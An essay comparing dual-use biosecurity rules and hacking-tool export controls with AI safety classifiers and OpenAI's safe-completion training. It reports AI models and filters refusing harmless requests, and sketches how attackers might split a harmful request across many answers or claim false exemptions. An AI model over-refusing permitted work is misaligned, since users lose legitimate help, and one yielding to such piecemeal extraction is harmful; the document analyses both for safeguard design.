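After the terrorist attacks of 2001, new US laws made laboratories register if they held certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and barred some people from holding them at all. In their 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expected these laws to reduce the risk of theft somewhat. A list of agents suits this purpose because an inspector can check whether a freezer contains a listed pathogen without judging anyone's motives.

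The Chemical Weapons Convention also has lists, called Schedules. According to the OPCW, which oversees the convention, the Schedules identify chemicals for verification and do not define chemical weapons, so a country can't escape the ban by choosing an unlisted chemical.

That precaution is necessary because any list becomes outdated as new dangers appear. A list also covers all work with the materials on it, including work that adds no risk.

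### Seven classes of experiment

The 2004 report lists seven classes of "experiments of concern", so that review would cover experiments as well as materials. These experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, give a microbe resistance to useful drugs, make it more virulent, make it spread more easily, change which hosts it infects, help it evade detection, or turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon. Anthropic's categories of cybersecurity work are similar, since they mainly sort requests by activity.

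The classes aren't tied to particular pathogens, so they can cover dangers that nobody thought to list. In 2001, Australian researchers working on pest control reported that their altered version of mousepox, a virus of mice, killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is harmless to people, so it probably wouldn't be on a list of dangerous pathogens. But the result raised the worry that somebody could alter smallpox in the same way. The experiment clearly belongs in the class about vaccines.

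However, the classes overlap with everyday microbiology. According to the National Academies report, most experiments on disease-causing microbes are meant to find out what makes them cause disease. The committee therefore proposed reviewing experiments in the seven classes, not banning them. It argued that a ban without case-by-case assessment could hold back work on detecting and treating the same diseases. It also noted that both the Australian officials and the journal's editors had judged the mousepox paper worth publishing.

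The proposed review had two levels. A researcher would mark on a form whether a project fell into one of the classes, and the institution's biosafety committee would weigh the project's benefits against its danger. About 400 such committees already checked genetic engineering. The committees would approve most projects or refer them to a national committee, which could pass the hardest cases to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

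The committee expected the classes to become outdated too. It had limited them to microbes and plausible dangers, and it recommended a national advisory board to update them periodically.

### Purpose in the two weapons conventions

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies have used it to kill people. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention uses a general purpose criterion, which classifies a chemical by what people intend to do with it. The criterion also covers chemicals nobody has invented yet.

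Article II of the convention, in the OPCW text, counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" and only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A chemical is exempt only if it meets both conditions:

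permitted purpose AND consistent type and quantity

The second condition is a check on the first. A company that claims to make pesticide doesn't qualify if it holds far more of an ingredient than it could ever use.

The convention's definition of a weapons production facility is based on similar reasoning. A plant that makes an unlisted chemical can count as one if the chemical could be used as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. Inspectors can therefore infer that a plant has a forbidden purpose if it has no other plausible one.

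Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applies much the same test to microbes and toxins. A footnote in the Federal Register (2014), the US government's official journal, summarises the article as a ban on types and quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Quantity is a weaker check here because a small stock of microbes can multiply into a large one. The biological convention also has no inspectorate like the OPCW.

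A purpose test is also limited in research because it is designed to stop weapons, not accidents. A scientist who makes a virus more contagious to prepare a vaccine has a peaceful purpose, but the virus could still escape.

### US policy from 2012 to 2024

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) set up regular review of government research on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. A second policy, in 2014, made universities and other institutions responsible for finding such research and managing its risks. NIH's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014) acknowledges that much life-science research could count as dual use, so the policies needed a narrow scope.

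Training slides from ASPR, the health department's office for emergency preparedness, show a test with three steps:

1. Does the research involve one of 15 listed agents or toxins?
2. Does it aim to produce one of seven listed effects?
3. Does it meet the definition of dual use research of concern?

The first step concerns the material, the second concerns the activity, and the third is a judgment about hazard. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* defines dual use research of concern as work that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. Research that met all three criteria received extra oversight and a plan to reduce the risks, so it could usually continue.

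An institutional committee made this judgment. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, for example, *Dual Use Research of Concern DURC Subcommittee Policy* (Bernard and Moritz, 2015) required the university to keep records of reviews and risk plans and to report any breach to the funder within 30 days. Like the school's attendance rule, this arrangement delegates the judgment.

Requiring both a listed agent and a listed effect keeps the committee's workload small, but it exempts projects that have only one of them. Suppose that 50 of a university's 1,000 projects use a listed agent, 50 aim at a listed effect, and 5 do both. The committee assesses those 5 instead of the 95 that do at least one, so it never assesses the 45 that aim at a listed effect with an unlisted agent. The mousepox experiment would have been exempt for this reason, as would an experiment on a coronavirus, since none of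 the 15 listed agents was a coronavirus.

The government's separate 2017 guidance for pathogens that might cause a pandemic also had gaps. In 2022, an advisory board proposed extending review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) pointed out in The New York Times that Covid kills a much smaller share of the people it infects than Ebola does, but devastated the world because it is so contagious.

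Funding also affected which projects needed a review. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, Boston University officials said that one disputed study fell outside the rules because the federal government hadn't paid for it. The source of the money doesn't indicate how hazardous a study is, but funding gives an agency the power to impose conditions.

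In May 2024, the White House published a broader policy that replaced the short list with wide categories of pathogens and described the experiments of concern in more detail (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). One category still required a listed agent and a listed outcome, while another covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic after researchers enhanced them. More studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

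The policy was due to take effect a year later. On May 5, 2025, an executive order told agencies to revise or replace it.

### The 2025 pause and the 2026 ban

The order targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research". In the NIH notice that the University of Maine passed on to its staff, this meant research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more transmissible or more able to cause disease. NIH said it would end support for such work in countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest until a new policy was in place. It also told the researchers it funded to check their own projects.

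Some researchers welcomed tighter rules, but the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts found the wording vague and so broad that it could curtail studies with little risk and large potential benefits.

The new policy came more than a year later. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, drops the list of agents. It bans federal funding for research that meets both of these conditions:

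- It seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one.
- It could result in "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

The seven outcomes closely follow the effects in the 2012 policy, and five of them also correspond to classes in the 2004 report. The two that don't are making a host population more susceptible and recreating an eradicated or extinct agent. The 2004 committee had proposed its outline as a reason for discussion. With the condition about consequences added, that outline became the definition of research that the government won't fund.

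Without a list, the policy covers a very wide range of organisms. Its definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, so some ordinary moulds qualify. The policy therefore relies mainly on its condition about consequences to exclude harmless research, and applying that condition takes much more judgment than checking a list.

Research goes to review if it could "potentially" produce an outcome and serious consequences. The researcher and an institutional committee assess its risks and benefits, and a single outside body then recommends whether the agency should fund it. Experts must think the outcome has more than a trivial chance, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

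The reviewers' job has also changed. Earlier policies required safeguards for a dangerous project, but under the 2026 policy a risk plan must ensure that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place, so a plan for doing that research safely is not acceptable.

The policy covers a project that carries a substantial risk of a listed outcome, even if the researchers have good intentions. Purpose still has some bearing, because a footnote allows reviewers to weigh the value of medical countermeasures against the possible harm. The policy also bans funding for life-science research in countries of concern, regardless of topic, so this rule depends on where the work happens and who does it. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, is not prohibited unless it involves one of these countries or entities.

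Under the policy's timetable, the outside review body was due by mid-October 2026 and the detailed guidance by mid-November, and institutions had until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects paused until the agency had its own rules for applying the policy, and in September NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed them as paused.

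NIH is considering a similar change in laboratory safety. Its current guidelines apply to research that uses a particular technique, the recombination or synthesis of genetic material. A draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to all biohazards while reducing bureaucracy for low-risk work.

The World Health Organization avoided choosing a single test in its 2022 guidance framework for responsible use of the life sciences. The framework covers laboratory safety, laboratory security and the oversight of dual-use research together. It offers voluntary principles and practical tools that governments, funders, institutions and publishers can adapt to their circumstances. This flexibility makes reviewers less likely to miss a new hazard because of an outdated list, but two countries could follow the framework faithfully and reach different decisions about the same experiment.

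### Two projects under each test

Two hypothetical projects, both federally funded and in the United States, show how far the tests disagree. In the harmless one, a hospital laboratory keeps a tiny amount of a listed toxin to check that a diagnostic test works. In the borderline one, virologists alter an unlisted animal virus to learn whether it could infect a new host, so that they can prepare a vaccine.

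| Test | Toxin for a diagnostic test | Altered animal virus |
|---|---|---|
| List of agents alone | Covered | Missed |
| Seven classes of 2004 | Not covered | Goes to a biosafety committee |
| Weapons conventions | Allowed if the amount fits the purpose | Allowed if the amount fits the purpose |
| US policies of 2012 and 2014 | Passes at the second step, as there is no listed effect | Passes at the first step, as the virus is unlisted |
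| US policy of 2024 | No special review | Special review if the altered virus might cause a pandemic |
| US policy of 2026 | No outside review | Banned if it could have serious consequences, with outside review of uncertain cases |

A list alone misclassifies both projects, because it covers the toxin, which the laboratory isn't changing, and misses the virus. The activity test handles these two better, but it would also send a committee many harmless studies of what a virus can infect. That mistake is tolerable if the committee clears the studies quickly, but serious if the research has to stop.

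The conventions allow both projects, which is correct for treaties against weapons, but they leave the risk of an accident to other rules. The policies of 2012 and 2014 spare the hospital a full review but also fail to cover the virologists' project. The 2026 policy is the only one in the table that could stop the virus project outright. Whether it should do so depends on how likely the altered virus is to infect people and how much the work would help a vaccine, and reviewers can't tell either from the type of experiment.

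RefusalBench's dual-use label depends on the protein, so it is a material test. A classifier that blocked every request about altering viruses would apply an activity test, with no committee to correct its mistakes.

### How well review works

There is little direct evidence on whether different reviewers would reach the same decision. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) examined how biosafety staff interpreted and assessed the 2024 policy. Such research can reveal where staff find a rule unclear, but measuring agreement would require giving the same proposals to several committees and comparing their decisions.

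One case suggests that experts can disagree sharply. In late 2011, the US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that two journals leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing more from the researchers, it supported publishing both, but the vote on one was only 12 to 6. The new information was a good reason to change the recommendation, but it does not explain why a third of the board still disagreed. In the security tests described earlier, pairs of experts also gave the same risk rating only about half the time.

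Human review is therefore not a reliable standard for judging a classifier's accuracy. A stricter definition might make reviewers more consistent. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the new policy replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with "a single, clear standard". But even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter rules, said that the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Two people can also easily disagree about which experiments "could" have serious consequences.

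The burden on institutions is substantial. Those with projects that might qualify need a committee of at least five experts and an official who certifies that applications are accurate. Researchers must attest in writing whether each proposal meets the definitions, and institutions must provide annual training. The 2004 committee had warned that even its simpler system would need significant extra resources, but it did not estimate the cost.

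*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu, says that 40 US projects paused in 2025 would remain paused under the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The pause also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. By September 2026, these projects had waited more than a year.

These figures are evidence of over-inclusion, but they don't show how well review works, because the outside reviewers hadn't started. The government had paused projects that might meet a broad definition before it had anyone to clear the harmless ones. The figures also don't show how many projects researchers abandoned or never proposed.

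The penalties may discourage some harmless research. A researcher who fails to recognize and report unexpected dangerous research can lose current funding and access to federal life-science funds for up to five years. Reporting a harmless project only takes time, so it is safer to report too much or choose a different topic. This resembles a classifier's safety margin, except that each researcher sets it privately and nobody can measure it. Huxiu quotes the immunologist Gigi Gronvall, who believes the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research.

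### What reviewers have that a classifier lacks

In the US policies before 2026, a project's agent and experimental effect determined whether it needed a closer assessment, but not whether it could go ahead. The 2026 policy bans some research outright, but a ban still requires a judgment about consequences as well as a listed outcome. By contrast, when a safety classifier blocks a request, the decision is usually final for that model, even if a weaker model gives an answer.

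Anthropic's cyber safeguards also have two stages, but both use only the conversation, while human reviewers can find out much more.

Reviewers know who is asking because the 2026 policy requires researchers to name the key people on a project, along with their institutions and foreign collaborators. A classifier typically has only the user's own account of who they are.

Reviewers also deal with institutions that face heavier penalties for lying than an anonymous chatbot user, who risks losing an account. A university certifies its applications under penalty of law, and the outside body may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project raises no concern. These checks make honest answers more likely and help the government find hazards that the first stage missed.

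Reviewers also have time. The outside body should normally finish its review within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. During that period, reviewers can ask for more information or have the researchers change the experiment. After approval, the institution's committee checks the project at least once a year, and the researchers have to halt if the risk increases. A classifier produces its decision almost immediately, so the decision can't take into account what the user does next.

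Finally, researchers may be able to appeal. The 2014 policy told institutions to let researchers challenge a committee's decision that their work was of concern. The 2026 policy sets out no appeal, which makes it more like a classifier block than the policies it replaced were. A user can reword a blocked request, but this adds no evidence about the user's purpose, and an attacker would do the same.

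AI developers also can't check quantity, the check that makes the purpose test workable for chemicals. An inspector can compare a factory's stock with the amount its business needs, but the same written instructions can guide someone who wants a tiny sample and someone who wants a stockpile. The level of practical detail is some indication of purpose, but an honest researcher may need as much detail as an attacker.

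Developers could not give every flagged request this kind of review. In the earlier invented example, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate flagged about 10,900 of a million requests. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 1,800 hours, and few users would wait for the result. Human review makes more sense for a long research project, where the work is valuable enough to justify a delay and reviewers can question an institution.

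## What happened when export controls defined dangerous software by its function?

Export controls on hacking tools are a well-documented example of an activity test that covered too much. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate their export controls, added items connected with "intrusion software" to its lists and defined this software by what it does. Security researchers soon pointed out that much of their harmless work did the same things, and fixing the controls took most of a decade.

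The export controls were originally aimed at spyware. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) describes reports after the Arab Spring of 2011 that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to governments accused of serious human rights violations. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a law and policy site, that they wanted to curb the trade in such systems and did not mean to restrict the exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that researchers often use for legitimate purposes.

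### How harmless software fitted the definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) reproduces the agreed definition, which has two parts. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal sequence of steps so that it runs instructions from outside. In short:

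(avoids monitoring OR defeats protection) AND (takes or changes data OR runs outside instructions)

The definition did not depend on whether the device's owner had agreed. A criminal who breaks into a bank's network and a tester the bank has hired to look for weaknesses may use the same program in the same way. The definition did exclude a few kinds of tool by name, including debuggers and software for tracking lost equipment.

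The lists controlled the systems and software for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology (roughly, the technical know-how) for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself. If they had, anyone who took an infected laptop abroad might have broken the law.

This second layer was meant to let researchers freely exchange samples of malicious code. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, argued that it made things worse. Researchers increasingly share tools that find flaws and generate exploits automatically, and the lists controlled those tools. The controls could also cover vulnerability reports, since a convincing report often explains how to build a working exploit.

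Bratus and colleagues also thought the definition covered ordinary software. Microsoft's Detours library intercepts a program's normal steps so that engineers can monitor or patch it while it runs. BlackICE, an early personal firewall, installed itself by altering the way Windows ran. These examples are debatable because the definition also requires software to be designed or modified to evade monitoring or defeat protection, and neither product seems to have had that purpose. The argument is much stronger for penetration-testing tools, which imitate attackers and therefore often have to get past a system's defences.

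Their proposed replacement was "exfiltration software", meaning software that sends out data it did not create and does so without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. This definition is still based on function, but it also depends on consent, so it would exclude much authorised testing. It would also miss a program that damaged a computer without sending any data out.

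### The US draft of 2015

Wassenaar members agree on the lists, but each applies them through its own law. In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses many US exports, proposed a rule requiring a licence to send the listed items anywhere except Canada. The agency confirmed that the controls covered penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

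Under the draft, officials could ask to see an applicant's source code. They would normally refuse a licence for anything with rootkit capabilities, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day capabilities, which attack flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. The agency planned to treat many US companies and their close partners favourably and expected to issue broad licences. But it admitted it didn't know how the rule would affect businesses, and asked the public whether it would harm legitimate research.

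Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, said the rule would require the company to get thousands of licences, maybe tens of thousands. Google's engineers work in many countries, so the rule could cover their emails, bug-tracking systems and even some in-person conversations. Martin and Willis argued that nobody should need a licence to report a bug to the people who can fix it. The agency had said in its published FAQ that information about a vulnerability was not controlled, but Google believed it sometimes would be. Bratus (2015) also found that the FAQ left the rule overbroad and ambiguous.

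Some of the excess came from the American draft rather than the international text. According to the digital rights group EFF (2015), the UK's version did not affect vulnerability reporting or fuzzing (feeding a program unusual inputs to find flaws), but the US draft could be read to include both.

The agency received almost 300 comments. Many commenters objected to the rule's breadth and the burden of licensing, and warned that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple legitimate security research. The government decided that editing its own draft would not be enough, so it went back to Wassenaar in 2016 to renegotiate the control's text.

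### Exemptions by purpose and recipient

Wassenaar published three changes in December 2017. One narrowed the controls on tools for intrusion software by replacing "operation" and "communication" in the list of covered functions with the more specific "command and control". Another excluded products that only provide basic software updates. The third, which affected research most directly, exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

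The definitions of vulnerability disclosure and incident response depend on purpose and recipient. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. Incident response means giving necessary information about a security incident to the people responsible for dealing with it. The same technical description of a flaw could therefore be exempt when a researcher sends it to the software's maker but controlled when the researcher sells it to a spyware company.

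The US took almost four more years to adopt the revised controls. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sets out a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. In simplified form, an exporter has to work through four questions:

1. Is the item controlled at all? Published software is not, and neither is technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
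2. Is it going to one of the countries under the heaviest US restrictions? If so, ACE is not available.
3. Who will receive it? ACE excludes most government users in a longer list of countries, and private users in some of them. Private users still qualify if they are, for example, banks, insurers or medical institutions, or if the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
4. Does the exporter know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's authorisation? If so, ACE is not available.

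If a US company sells a controlled testing tool to a private hospital in a country on the stricter part of that list, the sale can qualify for ACE. A sale of the same tool to that country's interior ministry would normally need a licence. The definition of intrusion software is the same in both cases, and the exemptions distinguish them.

### Who decides whether an export is exempt

In most cases, the exporter makes the first decision about whether an export qualifies for ACE. Using ACE requires no application or paperwork for the agency. But the agency can demand information about exports treated as exempt, and a company that doesn't qualify can still apply for a licence.

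The arrangement relies on exporters understanding the rule. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), a law firm's analysis, described the exception as "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of exports. The agency was more optimistic, estimating that 1,010 shipments a year in the newly controlled categories would qualify and 50 would need a licence application, so about 95% would avoid one. It based the estimate on general trade figures because nobody had counted shipments of these tools.

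The agency estimated that paperwork for the whole rule would cost $2,520 a year, based on 170 licence applications taking about half an hour each at $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate. The figure leaves out the time companies spend working out whether they need a licence, which is probably the largest cost.

The final rule of May 2022 (Federal Register, 2022) clarified some points after 12 further comments. Several commenters found "government end user" too vague, so the agency added a detailed list of examples. The agency rejected a request to drop the condition for people acting on a government's behalf. A company had warned that it would have to check a researcher's government ties before discussing a bug. The agency agreed that this would sometimes happen but considered it necessary.

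Others wanted the exemptions to cover exploits that researchers share to prevent future attacks, not only those shared to fix a known flaw. The agency left the definitions unchanged, saying that many of the activities people worried about did not need a licence. It also closed a loophole that would have let an exporter add encryption features to a hacking tool to move it into a category whose licence exception had no condition about unauthorised use.

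A company that follows these rules might write a flowchart for its staff that lists the restrictions, the exemptions and the compliance officer who settles doubtful cases. The flowchart would have the same abstract structure as the school's attendance policy, and it would also contain words like "exploit" and "intrusion" that could trigger a refusal by themselves.

### Later controls on surveillance tools

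The 2013 definition of intrusion software still applied in February 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In 2021, the EU added a control based on purpose. Exporters must seek approval for surveillance tools that are not on a control list if they become aware that a buyer is likely to use them for human rights violations. SIPRI reports that authorities have made limited use of this control.

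Further international fixes to the controls look difficult. Bromley and Maletta write that the current international environment limits Wassenaar's ability to lead on new controls, and states have turned to other forums, such as the Pall Mall Process that France and the UK launched in 2024. Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, still found that a lack of guidance was limiting the use of controls on commercial hacking tools. Export rules are also harder to apply when companies let customers use spyware over the internet without sending them a copy.

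### Research withheld and licences sought

Two well-documented cases of the controls holding back security work date from 2015. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) describes Grant Willcox, a student at Northumbria University in England who had found ways to bypass a Microsoft security tool. He left the exploits out of his dissertation, citing the export rules and the university's ethics board. The board separately objected that someone might use the exploits to attack a company, so he might not have published them even without the export rules.

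Willcox said he was keeping the exploits private until he could get legal advice. If the UK's version of the rules was as narrow as EFF believed, he may have withheld material he was free to share. An unclear rule can discourage harmless work that it doesn't cover, especially when the person interpreting it is an undergraduate without a lawyer.

In the other case, HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Japan, which was due to go ahead without it. HP's security group normally bought the flaws that contestants demonstrated and immediately passed the details to the affected companies. HP told Threatpost, a security news site, that it saw no quick and easy way to get licences during a live event. It reportedly spent more than a million dollars on legal advice, but wouldn't confirm the figure. This is better evidence than Willcox's case, because HP blamed licensing alone and the contest existed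 to get flaws fixed.

Both cases predate the 2017 exemptions, and Threatpost called Willcox's one of the few publicly reported casualties. But people rarely announce research they decided not to do, so the true number could be much higher.

Licence figures suggest that the formal burden is now small, at least in Europe. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 320 applications to export surveillance tools in 2024. Only 18 of these concerned intrusion software, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Google alone had expected to file thousands of applications, though under the broader US draft. The figures also don't measure how many exporters decided that they were exempt, or gave up.

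EU states approved 293 exports of surveillance tools that year and refused 13, about 4% of decisions. In 2023 they approved 330 and refused 20. These figures don't show whether the controls reduced harmful sales. A low refusal rate could mean that officials approve too many exports, or that companies don't apply for sales they expect officials to reject. The published data list the types of technology and the destinations separately, so outsiders can't tell which tools went where, according to Quartz (2026), reporting on research by Human Rights Watch.

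Bromley and Maletta conclude that export controls and sanctions have produced significant results, including agreed technical definitions, records of who exports what, and the power to stop sales and prosecute offenders. These achievements do not show that the spyware trade shrank. Reports of governments using spyware against journalists and political opponents continued into the 2020s, and about a third of the 188 manufacturers that the researchers' institute identified are outside the 43 states that have promised to use export controls against such abuse.

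Dragos Ruiu, who organises the conference that hosted the Japanese contest, told Threatpost that the control "stops the good guys and doesn't do diddly to the bad guys". The evidence is too thin to support either claim, though it does show that the early version of the control stopped some of the good guys.

### Comparison with AI safeguards

The export controls show that a description of what dangerous software does can also fit the work of people defending against it. An AI developer could make the same mistake when writing rules for a classifier. If the rules described attacks only by function, the training examples would probably teach the classifier to block authorised testing too. However, the Wassenaar definition was a technical description written by people, so its failure is not evidence that models learn abstract structures from examples and refuse because of them.

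The exemptions would also be hard for a classifier to copy. ACE depends on who receives a tool and whether the owner of the target system has agreed to its use. Like a life-science reviewer, an exporter can find out who is asking and why, and faces penalties for ignoring warning signs. EU states imposed 144 penalties in 2024 for breaches of export rules on all kinds of dual-use goods. A classifier can't make such checks, so an attacker could qualify for the same exemption by typing "this is for vulnerability disclosure".

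Another difference is that outsiders could read the US draft and object before it took effect. The government withdrew it, so no American company ever needed a licence under it. An exporter can also appeal if the agency refuses a licence. Users of Fable 5 can read Anthropic's categories of cybersecurity work, but they can't see exactly where the classifier's boundary lies.

Public rule-making was much slower, however. The US controls took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision of December 2013, whereas Anthropic replaced its biology classifier about eight weeks after launch. Governments can also act quickly and without consultation, as the US did when it imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release. A developer could get some of the benefits of public consultation and still move quickly by publishing its draft rules for comment while retraining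 the classifier every few weeks. Publishing the rules in full might help attackers find gaps, but the developer could publish the categories and exemptions without the exact thresholds.

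## Can safeguards judge the answer or the user instead of the form of the request?

The revised export controls treat the same technical description differently depending on who receives it and why. AI developers now collect similar information about some of their users. They have also tried judging what an answer would let someone do rather than what the request looks like. Either approach could prevent many refusals of harmless requests, but the first needs information that a chatbot rarely has, and the second depends on recognising when an answer is hazardous.

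### Two questions about fireworks

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to judge answers. It starts with a user who asks which battery, wiring and current will reliably ignite pyrogen, a material used in fireworks, from 25 metres away. OpenAI's o3, which had ordinary refusal training, gave a full answer with component specifications. When the researchers asked for the same information in a prompt that opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 refused in one sentence.

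The researchers label the second prompt malicious, but that is too strong, because it doesn't state a harmful aim either. Full answers to the two prompts would be equally hazardous, so the difference in o3's responses must have come from the wording, unless it was chance.

OpenAI's older policy made this kind of mistake more likely. It required models to refuse prompts that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, as well as prompts that too closely resembled them. The test in the newer policy is whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", which is close to a test of uplift. The factors include step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and help with ideas. For example, a model may give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, but not instructions that someone could follow.

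Under the policy, the user's intention still matters in one situation. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else.

### How safe-completion training works

The training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the policy for the prompt's category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and writes its reasoning and an answer. Another model removes unsafe answers. The developers then fine-tune the new model on the remaining examples without showing it the policy, so it has to learn to recall the policy.

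Earlier safety training taught the model to choose between complying and refusing. Safe-completion training adds a middle option: the model can give general guidance but leave out operational details. When the model has to refuse altogether, it should briefly explain why and suggest an alternative.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, with the reward

r = h × s

where h is the helpfulness of the answer and s is its safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a useful alternative or a well-explained refusal. These invented scores show how the reward works for a borderline request:

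| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Stock refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a completely unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. For a harmless request, full instructions would score 1.0 for safety and get a reward of 0.9. A stock refusal would lose most of that reward, so the training directly penalises over-refusal.

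This depends on accurate safety scores. If the grader mistakenly gave the full answer to a harmless request a safety score of 0.5, that answer's reward would fall to 0.45, and the model would get a higher reward for general guidance. It would then learn to answer such requests vaguely instead of refusing them. The graders are also trained models, so they could learn to treat the same harmless features as signs of harm, and they might need matched harmless examples like those Xue and colleagues used.

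### Results against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the first production model trained with safe completions. That comparison isolates the effect of safety training less well because the models differ in many other ways. A reasoning model graded four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

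In the controlled comparison, safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. The average helpfulness of safe answers rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

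The large gain on malicious prompts comes partly from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and safety education 2. Some honest users may still have benefited, since the researchers say their classifier labelled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. The small gain on benign prompts is more relevant to over-refusal, but it is an average and doesn't show how many harmless requests the models refused.

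The researchers also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each set of comparisons. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
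| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The automatic grader judged safety by OpenAI's own policies, which the models had also learned in training, but human raters applying their own standards reached similar conclusions. This is good evidence that safe completions work better than plain refusals on prompts like these.

The results were similar on 620 prompts related to biological risk. The controlled model with safe completions was as safe as the model it was compared with and about half a point more helpful. The grader rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to these prompts, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

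A filter can cancel much of this benefit, because a model that has learned to give careful partial answers can't give one if it never receives the request. In the test of biology agents described earlier, OpenAI's filter blocked far more routine tasks than GPT-5.5 itself refused.

To make refusals more constructive, *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's activations towards explanations and safer alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. This may make a mistaken refusal less annoying, but the user still doesn't get the answer they asked for.

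### Harm spread over several answers

GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question shows the appeal and the main weakness of judging the answer. The model declined to give currents, battery types or wire lengths. Instead, it recommended fire-safety standards and certified firing systems, and referred the user to the manufacturer's data sheet for the ignition currents. It also offered to write out the circuit equations without numbers, for the user to fill in with the manufacturer's values.

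A user who followed both suggestions would end up with much the same calculation that o3 provided. Following them takes more effort and some knowledge of electronics, which raises the barrier to misuse slightly. But the model withheld values that it treated as available from the manufacturer, which suggests that its response depended more on how practical the answer was than on how much uplift it gave.

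The same problem is far more serious for weapons. If a developer allows any answer that supplies up to 10% of what a harmful project needs, twenty answers that each supply a different 5% would together supply everything. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers try to move a model gradually from general discussion to specifics. Their reward can penalise an answer that gives those specifics, but it scores each prompt-answer pair separately, so it doesn't add up what someone has collected across conversations.

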